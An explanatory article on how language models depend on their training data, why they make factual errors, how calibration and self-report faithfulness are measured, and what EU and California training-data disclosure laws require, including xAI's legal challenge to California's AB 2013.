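# Can a language model explain its reliance on training data and its potential for error?

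## How does a language model depend on its training data, and why does it err?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When a user asks an assistant where an answer came from, or points out a mistake, it usually replies that the model learned from training data and may be wrong. This is true of every answer the model gives, so the user learns nothing about the one in question. Whether a more informative reply is possible depends on what training does with text and why the trained model makes mistakes.

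### From text to weights

A language model is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations plus a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what those operations produce. The weights start out random. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, a program feeds the model passages from a very large corpus, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. After training on enough passages about Dante's birthplace, the model assigns "Florence" a high probability after "Dante was born in".

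Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and later phases, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The developers then trained the models on another 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and on 50 or 100 billion more to accustom them to long documents. In post-training, they used example responses (supervised fine-tuning), then pairs of a better and a worse response (preference tuning), and finally reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program reinforces the attempts that score well.

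*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pretraining text at 23.7 terabytes and its post-training text at 180 gigabytes, under 1 per cent of the total, assuming four bytes a token. Most of the facts probably come from pretraining, while the assistant's manner, including stock phrases about its own limits, probably owes much more to post-training.

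### Why the weights hold no list of sources

Every training document shifts the same weights. The final weights reflect the accumulated effect of all those shifts, and no weight belongs to any one document. Training also doesn't penalize the model for failing to retain where a passage came from, unless the text names the source.

A language model can also store only a small fraction of its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models, some of them on random data with no patterns to learn, and found that memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites this figure alongside an earlier estimate of 2 bits and gives a range of 2 to 4. At 3.6 bits, a model with 32 billion parameters could hold about 14 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of Olmo 3's training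 text. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model that Morris and colleagues measured had 1.5 billion parameters. Models can still reproduce some passages word for word, especially ones that recur in the corpus, but they retain most of the text only as general patterns.

Anyone who wants to know what an answer rests on can therefore turn to three places, and they offer different kinds of evidence:

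- The developer's documents, such as the Olmo 3 report, describe the corpus and the training. They cover all answers at once and none in particular.
- An outside tool is software that searches the training corpus or examines the weights. It can address a single answer, but usually only if the developer has released the data or the weights, as Olmo's has.
- The model's own words come out of the same next-token process as the rest of its text. "I learned this from an encyclopedia" is one more prediction, and the weights contain no list against which the model could check it.

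### Recall and retrieval

Everything so far concerns recall, in which the model answers from its weights alone. Many assistants can also search the web. In retrieval, a search program finds documents and adds their text to the model's input before the model answers. The reader can then open the page the text came from, which is not possible with recall.

Even when a linked page supports a model's answer, the model may not have drawn the answer from that page. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports research in which models favoured what they had memorised over what the prompt supplied.

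A model's skill at recalling facts can also differ from its skill at using a search tool. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scores the two on separate benchmarks. The recall benchmark consists of hard questions that the model must answer from memory, although Wikipedia contains the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6 per cent on recall and 73.2 per cent on search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4 and 83.8 per cent. The two benchmarks contain different questions, so the gap between the scores does not show exactly how much search helps, and Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Still, a statement about Claude Opus 4.5's reliability would clearly have been misleading if it ignored whether the model searched.

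### Rare facts

A language model's errors are closely connected to its dependence on training data, because it learns rare facts less well than common ones. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the expected change to the weights for a given fact is proportional to the fact's frequency in the corpus. When a fact is rare, the model can also often get a lower penalty by predicting a generic continuation than by giving the true name its small probability, so it produces a plausible but wrong answer.

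In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied models with public training corpora. They found that accuracy on a trivia question closely follows the number of training documents that mention both the main entity in the question and the one in the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were about 10,000. The count is a crude measure, because many of these documents don't help answer the question. Of 300 that the researchers labelled by hand, a third contained enough to answer it and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

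Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on questions about obscure things because those questions are harder. Human annotators who were given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data, and so did the models once the prompt contained the right Wikipedia paragraph. The researchers also trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a web corpus and once on the same corpus without any document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30 per cent of it. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. The two models barely differed on rare questions, since the first was already failing there. The experiment therefore shows that removing relevant documents makes good answers worse, and it is a natural extrapolation that adding them would improve bad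 answers.

They also estimated from the BLOOM models that matching human accuracy on rare questions through size alone would take 10^18 parameters (their introduction has a lower figure, 10^15). That now looks too pessimistic for Wikipedia-style facts, but the basic pattern has held up. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and ran the results through an automated checking service. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the quality of the references, on a scale from 0 to 1, fitted

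quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. On this fit, a tenfold larger literature helps about as much as doubling the size of the model. The two variables explain 60 per cent of the variation. At the bottom of the curve the generic continuation is plain to see: eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, were the same book with different years.

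The strongest model in the test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. I would not rely too heavily on that contrast.

Across all 24 topics, the size of the literature had almost no correlation with this model's scores (0.02). Smith and colleagues attribute that to a ceiling, since nearly all its references were correct. The study is correlational, and it uses the number of scholarly works as a proxy for frequency in training corpora that nobody outside the developers can inspect. Its lead author co-founded the checking service, and the other four authors carried out the human validation of that service.

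*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) adds a more serious qualification by separating whether a model has stored a fact from whether it can access it. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original passage up to the point where each fact appears. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it there, and as recalled only if the model could also answer four plain questions about it without the passage. Two of these questions were in reverse order ("Which band played its first gig at this club?" instead of "Where did this band play its first gig?").

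Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, yet failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly. Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5 per cent from the most-visited fifth, but it recalled only 63.3 per cent of the stored facts from the first group, compared with 84.6 per cent from the second. When allowed to reason at length before answering, models built to do so recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts they had missed.

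"My training data may not have covered that" is the wrong explanation for errors of this sort. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond Wikipedia, because developers are unlikely to leave Wikipedia out of a corpus, but an obscure report on rural schools may well be missing.

### Other kinds of error

Some facts are absent from the training data altogether. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that no corpus contains everything, but absence matters more for some facts than for others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) repeats a distinction from earlier theoretical work between facts a model can learn only by exposure, such as that *The Shining* came out in 1977, and facts it can work out without having seen them, such as that 2.345754 is less than 8.754.

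False training data causes a different kind of error. Pretraining has no built-in step that separates true text from false, so a model learns from both, and a popular misconception may be common in the data. Reputable sources also sometimes disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) introduces a set of 1,094 questions about little-known facts to test whether a model can recover the different verified accounts from memory or only one of them.

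Text that was accurate when a developer collected it can also be outdated by the time a user asks a question. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023, which may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami when asked what team Lionel Messi plays for. Training on more data from the same period would reinforce the mistake.

When reasoning fails, the model has every fact it needs but combines them badly. Each token depends on the ones before it, so an early mistake in a calculation carries through to the end. Some questions are also ambiguous. The answer to "Who won the 2023 World Cup?" could be Spain (women's football), Australia (men's cricket) or South Africa (men's rugby), so the useful response is to ask which tournament the user means.

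Depending on the cause, the remedy may be a search, a better source, a date, a second attempt at the working, or a question back to the user. A general caveat such as "I can make mistakes" doesn't identify which cause applies. Wrong answers also contain few clues, because an invented date reads just like a real one.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A model can at least attach a degree of confidence to each answer. It can give a stated confidence in its text ("I am 90 per cent sure"), or software can compute a token-probability confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its output tokens. Token-probability confidence partly reflects how plausible the wording is given the training data, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true.

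Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy: of the answers given 70 per cent confidence, about 70 per cent are right. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

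ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, states 90 per cent confidence in each, and gets six right. All ten fall into one group with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 30 percentage points. If the model instead states 60 per cent for all ten, the ECE is zero and the model is perfectly calibrated on this set, but the user still can't tell which four answers are wrong. Uzunoglu and colleagues similarly observe that, when a model assigns probabilities to whole statements, even a constant probability counts as calibrated if the grouping is coarse enough.

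Researchers commonly use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If a model gives six right answers and four wrong ones, all with the same confidence, then all 24 pairs of right and wrong answers are ties and the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

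| Confidence stated | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten answers | 30 points | 0.5 |
| 60% for all ten answers | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% for the six right answers, 95% for the four wrong ones | 38.6 points | 1.0 |

The last row, in which each stated value is its own group, has the worst calibration of the three because the model's stated confidence is 95 per cent for answers that are all wrong. A user who checked the least confident answers first would still find all four errors straight away.

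## What would count as a genuine explanation?

"I learned this from training data and may be wrong" is a self-report, meaning a statement a model makes about itself. It is accurate and explains almost nothing. A better statement, whether it comes from the model, its developer or an outside tool, should meet four conditions:

- It is true.
- It is specific to the answer or the kind of task.
- It results from the dependence or uncertainty it describes. If the answer had rested on different data, or the model had been surer of it, the statement would have been different.
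- It lets the listener act better, for instance by checking the answers most likely to be wrong.

A statement can meet some of these conditions and fail others, and the usual caveat meets only the first with any regularity.

### Why a general caveat cannot sort answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If every answer carries the caveat "I can make mistakes", the chance that any given answer is wrong is 20 per cent, the same as without the caveat. Now suppose the caveat appears on only 30 answers, and 15 of those are wrong. The chance of error is 50 per cent for these 30 and about 7 per cent for the other 70, which contain the remaining five errors.

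Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from:

odds of error given the caveat = odds of error beforehand × P(caveat | wrong) / P(caveat | right)

Before any caveat, the odds that an answer is wrong are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A general caveat appears with every answer, right or wrong, so the ratio of its rate among wrong answers to its rate among right ones is 1, and the odds stay the same. Making the caveat humbler or longer doesn't change this. The specific caveat appears with 15 of the 20 wrong answers (0.75) and 15 of the 80 right ones (0.1875). Its ratio is 4, which makes the odds even. The general caveat has an AUROC of 0.5, and the specific one has an AUROC of 0.78.

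A user with time to check 30 answers would find six errors on average by picking answers at random, and 15 by checking the ones with the specific caveat.

A general caveat can still be very useful to someone who didn't know the base rate of error. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. Checking an answer takes one minute and always reveals an error, while an undetected error wastes ten minutes, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10 per cent. A user who thinks the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time checks nothing and loses 200 minutes. If a general caveat convinces this user that the rate is 20 per cent, the user checks everything and spends 100 minutes. If specific caveats instead lead the user to check only 30 answers and miss five errors, the total falls to 80 minutes. In this example, most of the saving comes from learning the base rate.

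But "I can make mistakes" doesn't give the rate, and a user who already knows it gains nothing from reading the caveat again.

A specific caveat also isn't a reason to throw an answer away, since half of the 30 marked answers are right. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) makes this point with an imaginary AI agent that has one process for deciding which conclusions to keep and another for assessing whether they are justified. The agent keeps 140 conclusions that an outside evaluator has warned about. The second process rates 39 of them as justified, and 38 of those rest on sound reasoning. It rates the other 101 as unjustified, but 57 of those also rest on sound reasoning. Deleting the 101 would therefore lose more good conclusions than bad ones. They are still the ones worth verifying, because 44 per cent of them are unsound, compared with under 3 per cent of the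 39. A warning can therefore be useful even if it is wrong more often than it is right.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

A warning can help users tell right answers from wrong ones and still be a bad explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a fictional system that highlights the input words that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they trust the right outputs more and do better at their task, even though the highlighting doesn't reflect how the model produced its outputs.

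Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

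A language model's remarks about itself are likely to be plausible, because the model learned to write from text in which people explain themselves. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included brainstorming, picturing the savanna and reading the poem aloud several times. A human poet might well work that way, but the model could not read anything aloud before replying.

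Readers can't detect this sort of failure by asking whether an explanation seems reasonable. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, since any explanation simplifies the process it describes. They recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. The causal condition should also be treated as a matter of degree, so "I relied mainly on the search results" can be a good explanation even if the model's weights also contributed.

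### True for the wrong reason

A self-report can be true yet have no connection with the fact it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model (the standard design) because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Lindsey calls the missing property grounding. A grounded description would change if the internal state it describes were different.

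The usual caveat about training data has the same weakness. Comșa and Shanahan asked an older model, Gemini Pro 1.0, to estimate its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. The model falsely replied that it had no such setting, and supported this with the true statement that it was trained on a massive dataset of text and code.

Grounding matters because conditions change, and a phrase that a model has simply learned to repeat will be just as fluent when the answer comes from a web page or when a new version of the model makes half as many mistakes. To establish grounding, researchers have to change the state that the report describes and see whether the report changes, or examine the computation that produces it. Comparing one statement with the facts isn't enough, because an ungrounded report can be correct by luck.

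In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tried the second approach in a controlled case. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious characters with hidden preferences. For instance, a character choosing between washing machines might care a lot about noise and little about price. The training data contained only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much weight each character gave to each attribute.

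Early in training, the model's choices followed the intended preferences closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

The reports had become accurate, but they might still have come from a different process than the choices did. To test this, the researchers trained further small sets of weights, called adapters, on top of the two versions of the model and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in 32 models with accurate reports and 0.08 in 32 with inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports rely partly on the same mechanisms as the choices. However, the accurate models all used the later version and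 the inaccurate ones all used the earlier version, so some of the gap may reflect other differences between the versions.

### Does an explanation require privileged access?

Researchers have argued over a similar standard when asking whether language models can introspect. Human introspection supposedly involves privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that nobody else has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people notice without observing their own behaviour. For a model, privileged access means knowledge of itself that an outsider with the same public information would lack.

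Under Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. A model's account of how it wrote a poem about elephants fails this test, because the model is probably imitating human writers. Their positive example is sampling temperature. Whoever runs the model sets the temperature for each conversation, so the model can't have learned its current value in training. When they told Gemini Pro 1.0 that it had such a setting and asked whether it was high or low, the model cited the consistency of its recent responses and correctly estimated that it was "relatively low". When the temperature was high, the model answered the same question with a garbled denial. Comșa and Shanahan count the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affected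 the text and the text affected the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example involving a thermometer. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the reading when they wake up. If the person correctly reports a fever, the report is accurate and has the right kind of cause, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. Song and colleagues propose that introspection is a process that yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

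They also tested the temperature example on four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families. When asked to write a sentence and then judge their temperature from it, the models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" if it asked for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. Models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same sentences, and accuracy was no better than chance. These models are now old, so the result is limited evidence about current ones, but it does show how weak the causal link between a model's temperature and its report can be when one word in the prompt has a much stronger effect.

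In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that privileged access is necessary but argue that it isn't sufficient. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever a model's internal signals exceeded a certain size. The report would be accurate and based on the model's internal state, but the rule would not represent that state as the model's own. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states in this second-order way, and Lindsey has a similar requirement.

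Researchers disagree about how much the existing evidence shows. Lindsey inserted patterns for particular concepts into models' internal activity and asked the models whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues ran a version of this test on four open models and added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. The models often reported an injection in these trials too, so they may have been responding to anything unusual rather than to injections specifically. Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which a model learns to predict labels that researchers derive from its internal activity, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did about as well as the models.

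*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) takes a more favourable view. It defines introspection as a model's reasoning about its own policy, roughly how it would respond, and reports that frontier models have privileged access to their policies. Self-prediction tests, in which a model and an outsider both try to predict the model's behaviour, are relevant to that claim.

A user deciding whether to trust an answer doesn't need the model to have privileged access to its own states. A thermometer reading is useful to a patient even though a nurse could read it too. The user does need the model's report to track the relevant state reliably. Comșa and Shanahan's definition doesn't guarantee this, and Song and colleagues' experiments put it in doubt for sampling temperature. Second-order representation may matter a great deal to a theory of machine minds, but a caveat that reliably tracks the risk of error is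 useful without it.

Privileged access helps settle who should provide the explanation. If outsiders can identify the doubtful answers as easily and reliably as the model can, the model's own account adds little, and an outside tool is easier to audit. The tool may even do better. Agolli distinguishes information a system contains, information it uses to keep or abandon conclusions, and information available to its self-assessment. A model could contain a reliable sign of its own errors that never affects what it writes about itself.

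### People cannot name their sources either

One might object that these conditions hold models to a standard that people fail. Most people can't say where they learned that Paris is the capital of France. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) repeats an example in which people asked for their mother's maiden name answer at once, but when asked how they came up with it, can only say that it just came to them.

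People readily explain their choices, but often wrongly. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the word pairs raised the frequency of the intended responses, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students gave explanations such as "My mother uses Tide".

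Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their own behavior using general theories about plausible causes, and are sometimes right because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

This supports the causal condition. "My mother uses Tide" is a poor explanation for naming Tide if the word "ocean" was the cause, even when a human gives it. But human reports aren't always that inaccurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, then stated how much each of nine attributes had mattered to them. The stated weights correlated with the weights estimated from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 in a study of films. Observers who had seen all the choices were less accurate, so the reports did not rest only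 on evidence that observers could see.

The two findings are compatible, because people were deliberately comparing kitchens and traffic noise, whereas the position of the stockings influenced them without their noticing. Recalling a fact is more like recalling the maiden name than like making either of those judgments. The objection therefore works against requiring a model to name, from memory, the documents behind an answer, but not against requiring specific caveats. Someone who has forgotten where they learned a date may still know that they are unsure of it.

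### A developer's document may be enough

The other objection is that models don't need to explain themselves if developers publish truthful documents. A document can describe the training data and the measured error rate, and outsiders can hold the developer to it. For anything that applies to all answers, a document is clearly better than a self-report, because the developer can measure the base rate in tests and report it as a number instead of relying on a phrase the model has learned.

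A document can even be moderately specific. Suppose that of the 100 answers above, 60 concern well-known topics and include five errors, while 40 concern obscure ones and include 15. If the developer published those figures, users could see that the risk of error is about 8 per cent for well-known topics and 38 per cent for obscure ones. The measured errors would determine the published figures, so the document would also meet the causal condition at the level of topics, as long as the developer kept it up to date.

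A user could not learn from it which 15 of the 40 obscure answers were wrong. That information has to come with the answer, from the model or from a tool that examines it. The objection does show that a document can replace a model's general caveat more easily than any other part of its self-report.

### One answer in three versions

Imagine that someone asks a model when a bridge in a small town opened, and the model answers 1931. It could add any of the following:

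- **General caveat:** "I learned this from training data and can make mistakes."
- **Specific caveat:** "I'm fairly confident that it opened in the early 1930s, but the exact year could easily be wrong."
- **Caveat with traceable evidence:** "The county's 1932 road report, linked here, gives 1931. I found no second source for the year."

| Condition | General caveat | Specific caveat | Caveat with traceable evidence |
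|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes, if the answer came from memory | Only if years with this caveat are wrong more often than those without it | Only if the report exists and gives that year |
| Specific | No | Yes | Yes |
| Results from what it describes | Not if the same words follow every answer | Only if the caveat varies with the model's uncertainty | Only if the model used the report to answer |
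| Lets the reader act better | Only a reader who underestimated the risk | Yes, by checking the year | Yes, by opening the report |

The table assumes that readers notice caveats and respond sensibly to them, which only experiments with readers can establish.

A specific caveat, such as doubt about an exact year, is useful only if the model gives it more often when it is more likely to be wrong. If a model attaches the same doubt to every date, the caveat helps readers identify wrong dates no better than "I can make mistakes" would. Readers can't tell whether this is happening from one answer. They would need to compare the model's caveats with its accuracy across many answers that have been checked.

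Traceable evidence makes the reader less dependent on the model's self-knowledge. If a model says that a bridge opened in 1931 and links to a county report, the reader can look for the year in the report. Doing so checks the date but not the model's account of how it produced the answer. The link helps explain the answer if the model read the report first and would have answered differently without it. If software added the link after the model had answered from memory, the report is still good evidence for the date, but it played no part in the model's answer.

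## What must developers disclose, and what do they publish?

Developers know more than anyone else about their training data and how often their models make mistakes. The European Union's AI Act and California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) now require them to publish a summary of that data. Neither law requires a developer to tell the public how often a general-purpose model gets facts wrong.

### The European summary

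Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each provider must publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is mainly meant to help people, such as writers whose books a developer may have copied, enforce their rights. The Act therefore calls for a summary that is broad in scope rather than technically detailed.

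Providers have to follow a template from July 2025, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". It has three parts:

- **General information:** the provider, the model and the broad kinds of training data, such as text or images.
- **Data sources:** public datasets, private datasets, content crawled from websites, user data, synthetic data (which software generated) and anything else.
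- **Processing:** how the provider respected copyright holders' limits on text and data mining, and how it removed illegal content.

The template requires little precision. A provider gives the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. That range would include both Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens and a corpus a thousand times smaller. For crawled content, the provider lists the top 10 per cent of website domains by the amount taken from them, and smaller companies can list fewer.

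The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce it by demanding documents, ordering corrections and imposing fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission used these powers within a month. On 29 August its AI Office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A request does not establish that a company broke the law.

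### California's twelve items

AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces, requires each developer to post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers:

1. their sources or owners
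2. how they further the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, which may be a general range
4. the types of data points
5. whether they include data under copyright, trademark or patent
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why
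10. when the developer collected the data
11. when the developer first used them
12. whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security and integrity or operating aircraft, as well as defence systems available only to federal bodies. It contains no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law.

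According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the legislature's analysis described the bill's aim as letting consumers compare systems and "evaluate their confidence in the system". Users want much the same thing from a caveat, but none of the twelve required disclosures concerns accuracy.

The items do bear on it indirectly. Users can tell from the collection dates which events are too recent for a model to recall. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers who support the law also argue that undisclosed data can conceal benchmark contamination. Contamination means that test questions appear in the training data, so a model's published score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

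The Californian summaries are vague. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI began collecting data around 2018, and its summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI, which makes the Grok models, also names only broad groups. Neither summary shows whether the company trained on a particular web page.

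Some developers may be unable to give better answers. The UK's data protection regulator spent two years examining leading developers and found that many did not sufficiently understand whether their training data contained personal data, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*. Several have since improved their practices or promised to. But not every developer has had the knowledge of its training data needed to answer the seventh item on California's list.

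### The trade-secret argument

xAI, which is now called SpaceX SI, sued California on 29 December 2025. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asks a federal court to block the law while the case continues. The company claims that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow.

The property in question is xAI's knowledge of its datasets. The company argues that a model is only as good as its data, so developers spend heavily to find sources their rivals don't use. In its lawyers' example, many developers might collect legal rulings from court websites, but one might also use Justia, a less obvious source, and train its model better as a result. If that developer had to name Justia in a public summary, its rivals could immediately use it too. xAI makes similar claims about the size of its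 datasets and how it cleans them, and argues that even a combination of public sources can be a trade secret.

This argument has some merit. Learning that a source improves a model can require expensive experiments, while copying the choice costs far less. xAI also argues that consumers care much more about how a model performs than about technical details of its data. That is largely true of users who want to know whether an answer is right.

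Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims abstract because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. On the free-speech claim, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech. He decided only whether xAI was likely to win. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", which is less than an injunction requires.

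xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The state's lawyers told the court that the summaries contain factual information to help consumers choose between products, and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The company replied that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals.

A panel of judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the panel appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent Ninth Circuit decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused the original case until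 the appeal is over.

Mondaq's account of the March ruling notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries without apparent difficulty. This is weaker evidence against xAI than it seems, because a summary that pools all of a company's systems into a few broad categories reveals no secrets and very little of use to the public. The trade-secret objection would be stronger if California required enough detail to make the summaries useful.

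### How good are the European summaries?

Blankvoort and colleagues have built a method for grading the summaries that the AI Act requires. They divide each summary into eight sections and check it against 242 questions, such as whether the provider has given a contact address. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partially sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0) and multiplies the score by a weight for the question's importance. The scores feed into two grades, each running from A+ to F:

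- **Transparency** covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct.
- **Usefulness** covers whether people can easily find, navigate and understand it, so that they can act on it.

In January 2026 the researchers found only four published summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best was for Apertus, a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative, which earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. Microsoft answered the template's question about the use of public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

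The number of summaries has grown quickly since then. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that continues the audit, listed 80. The researchers had graded 64 and were still evaluating the other 16. They also found no summary for 46 models that they believe need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5. They call this finding preliminary, and some of the missing summaries may exist but be hard to find.

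| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
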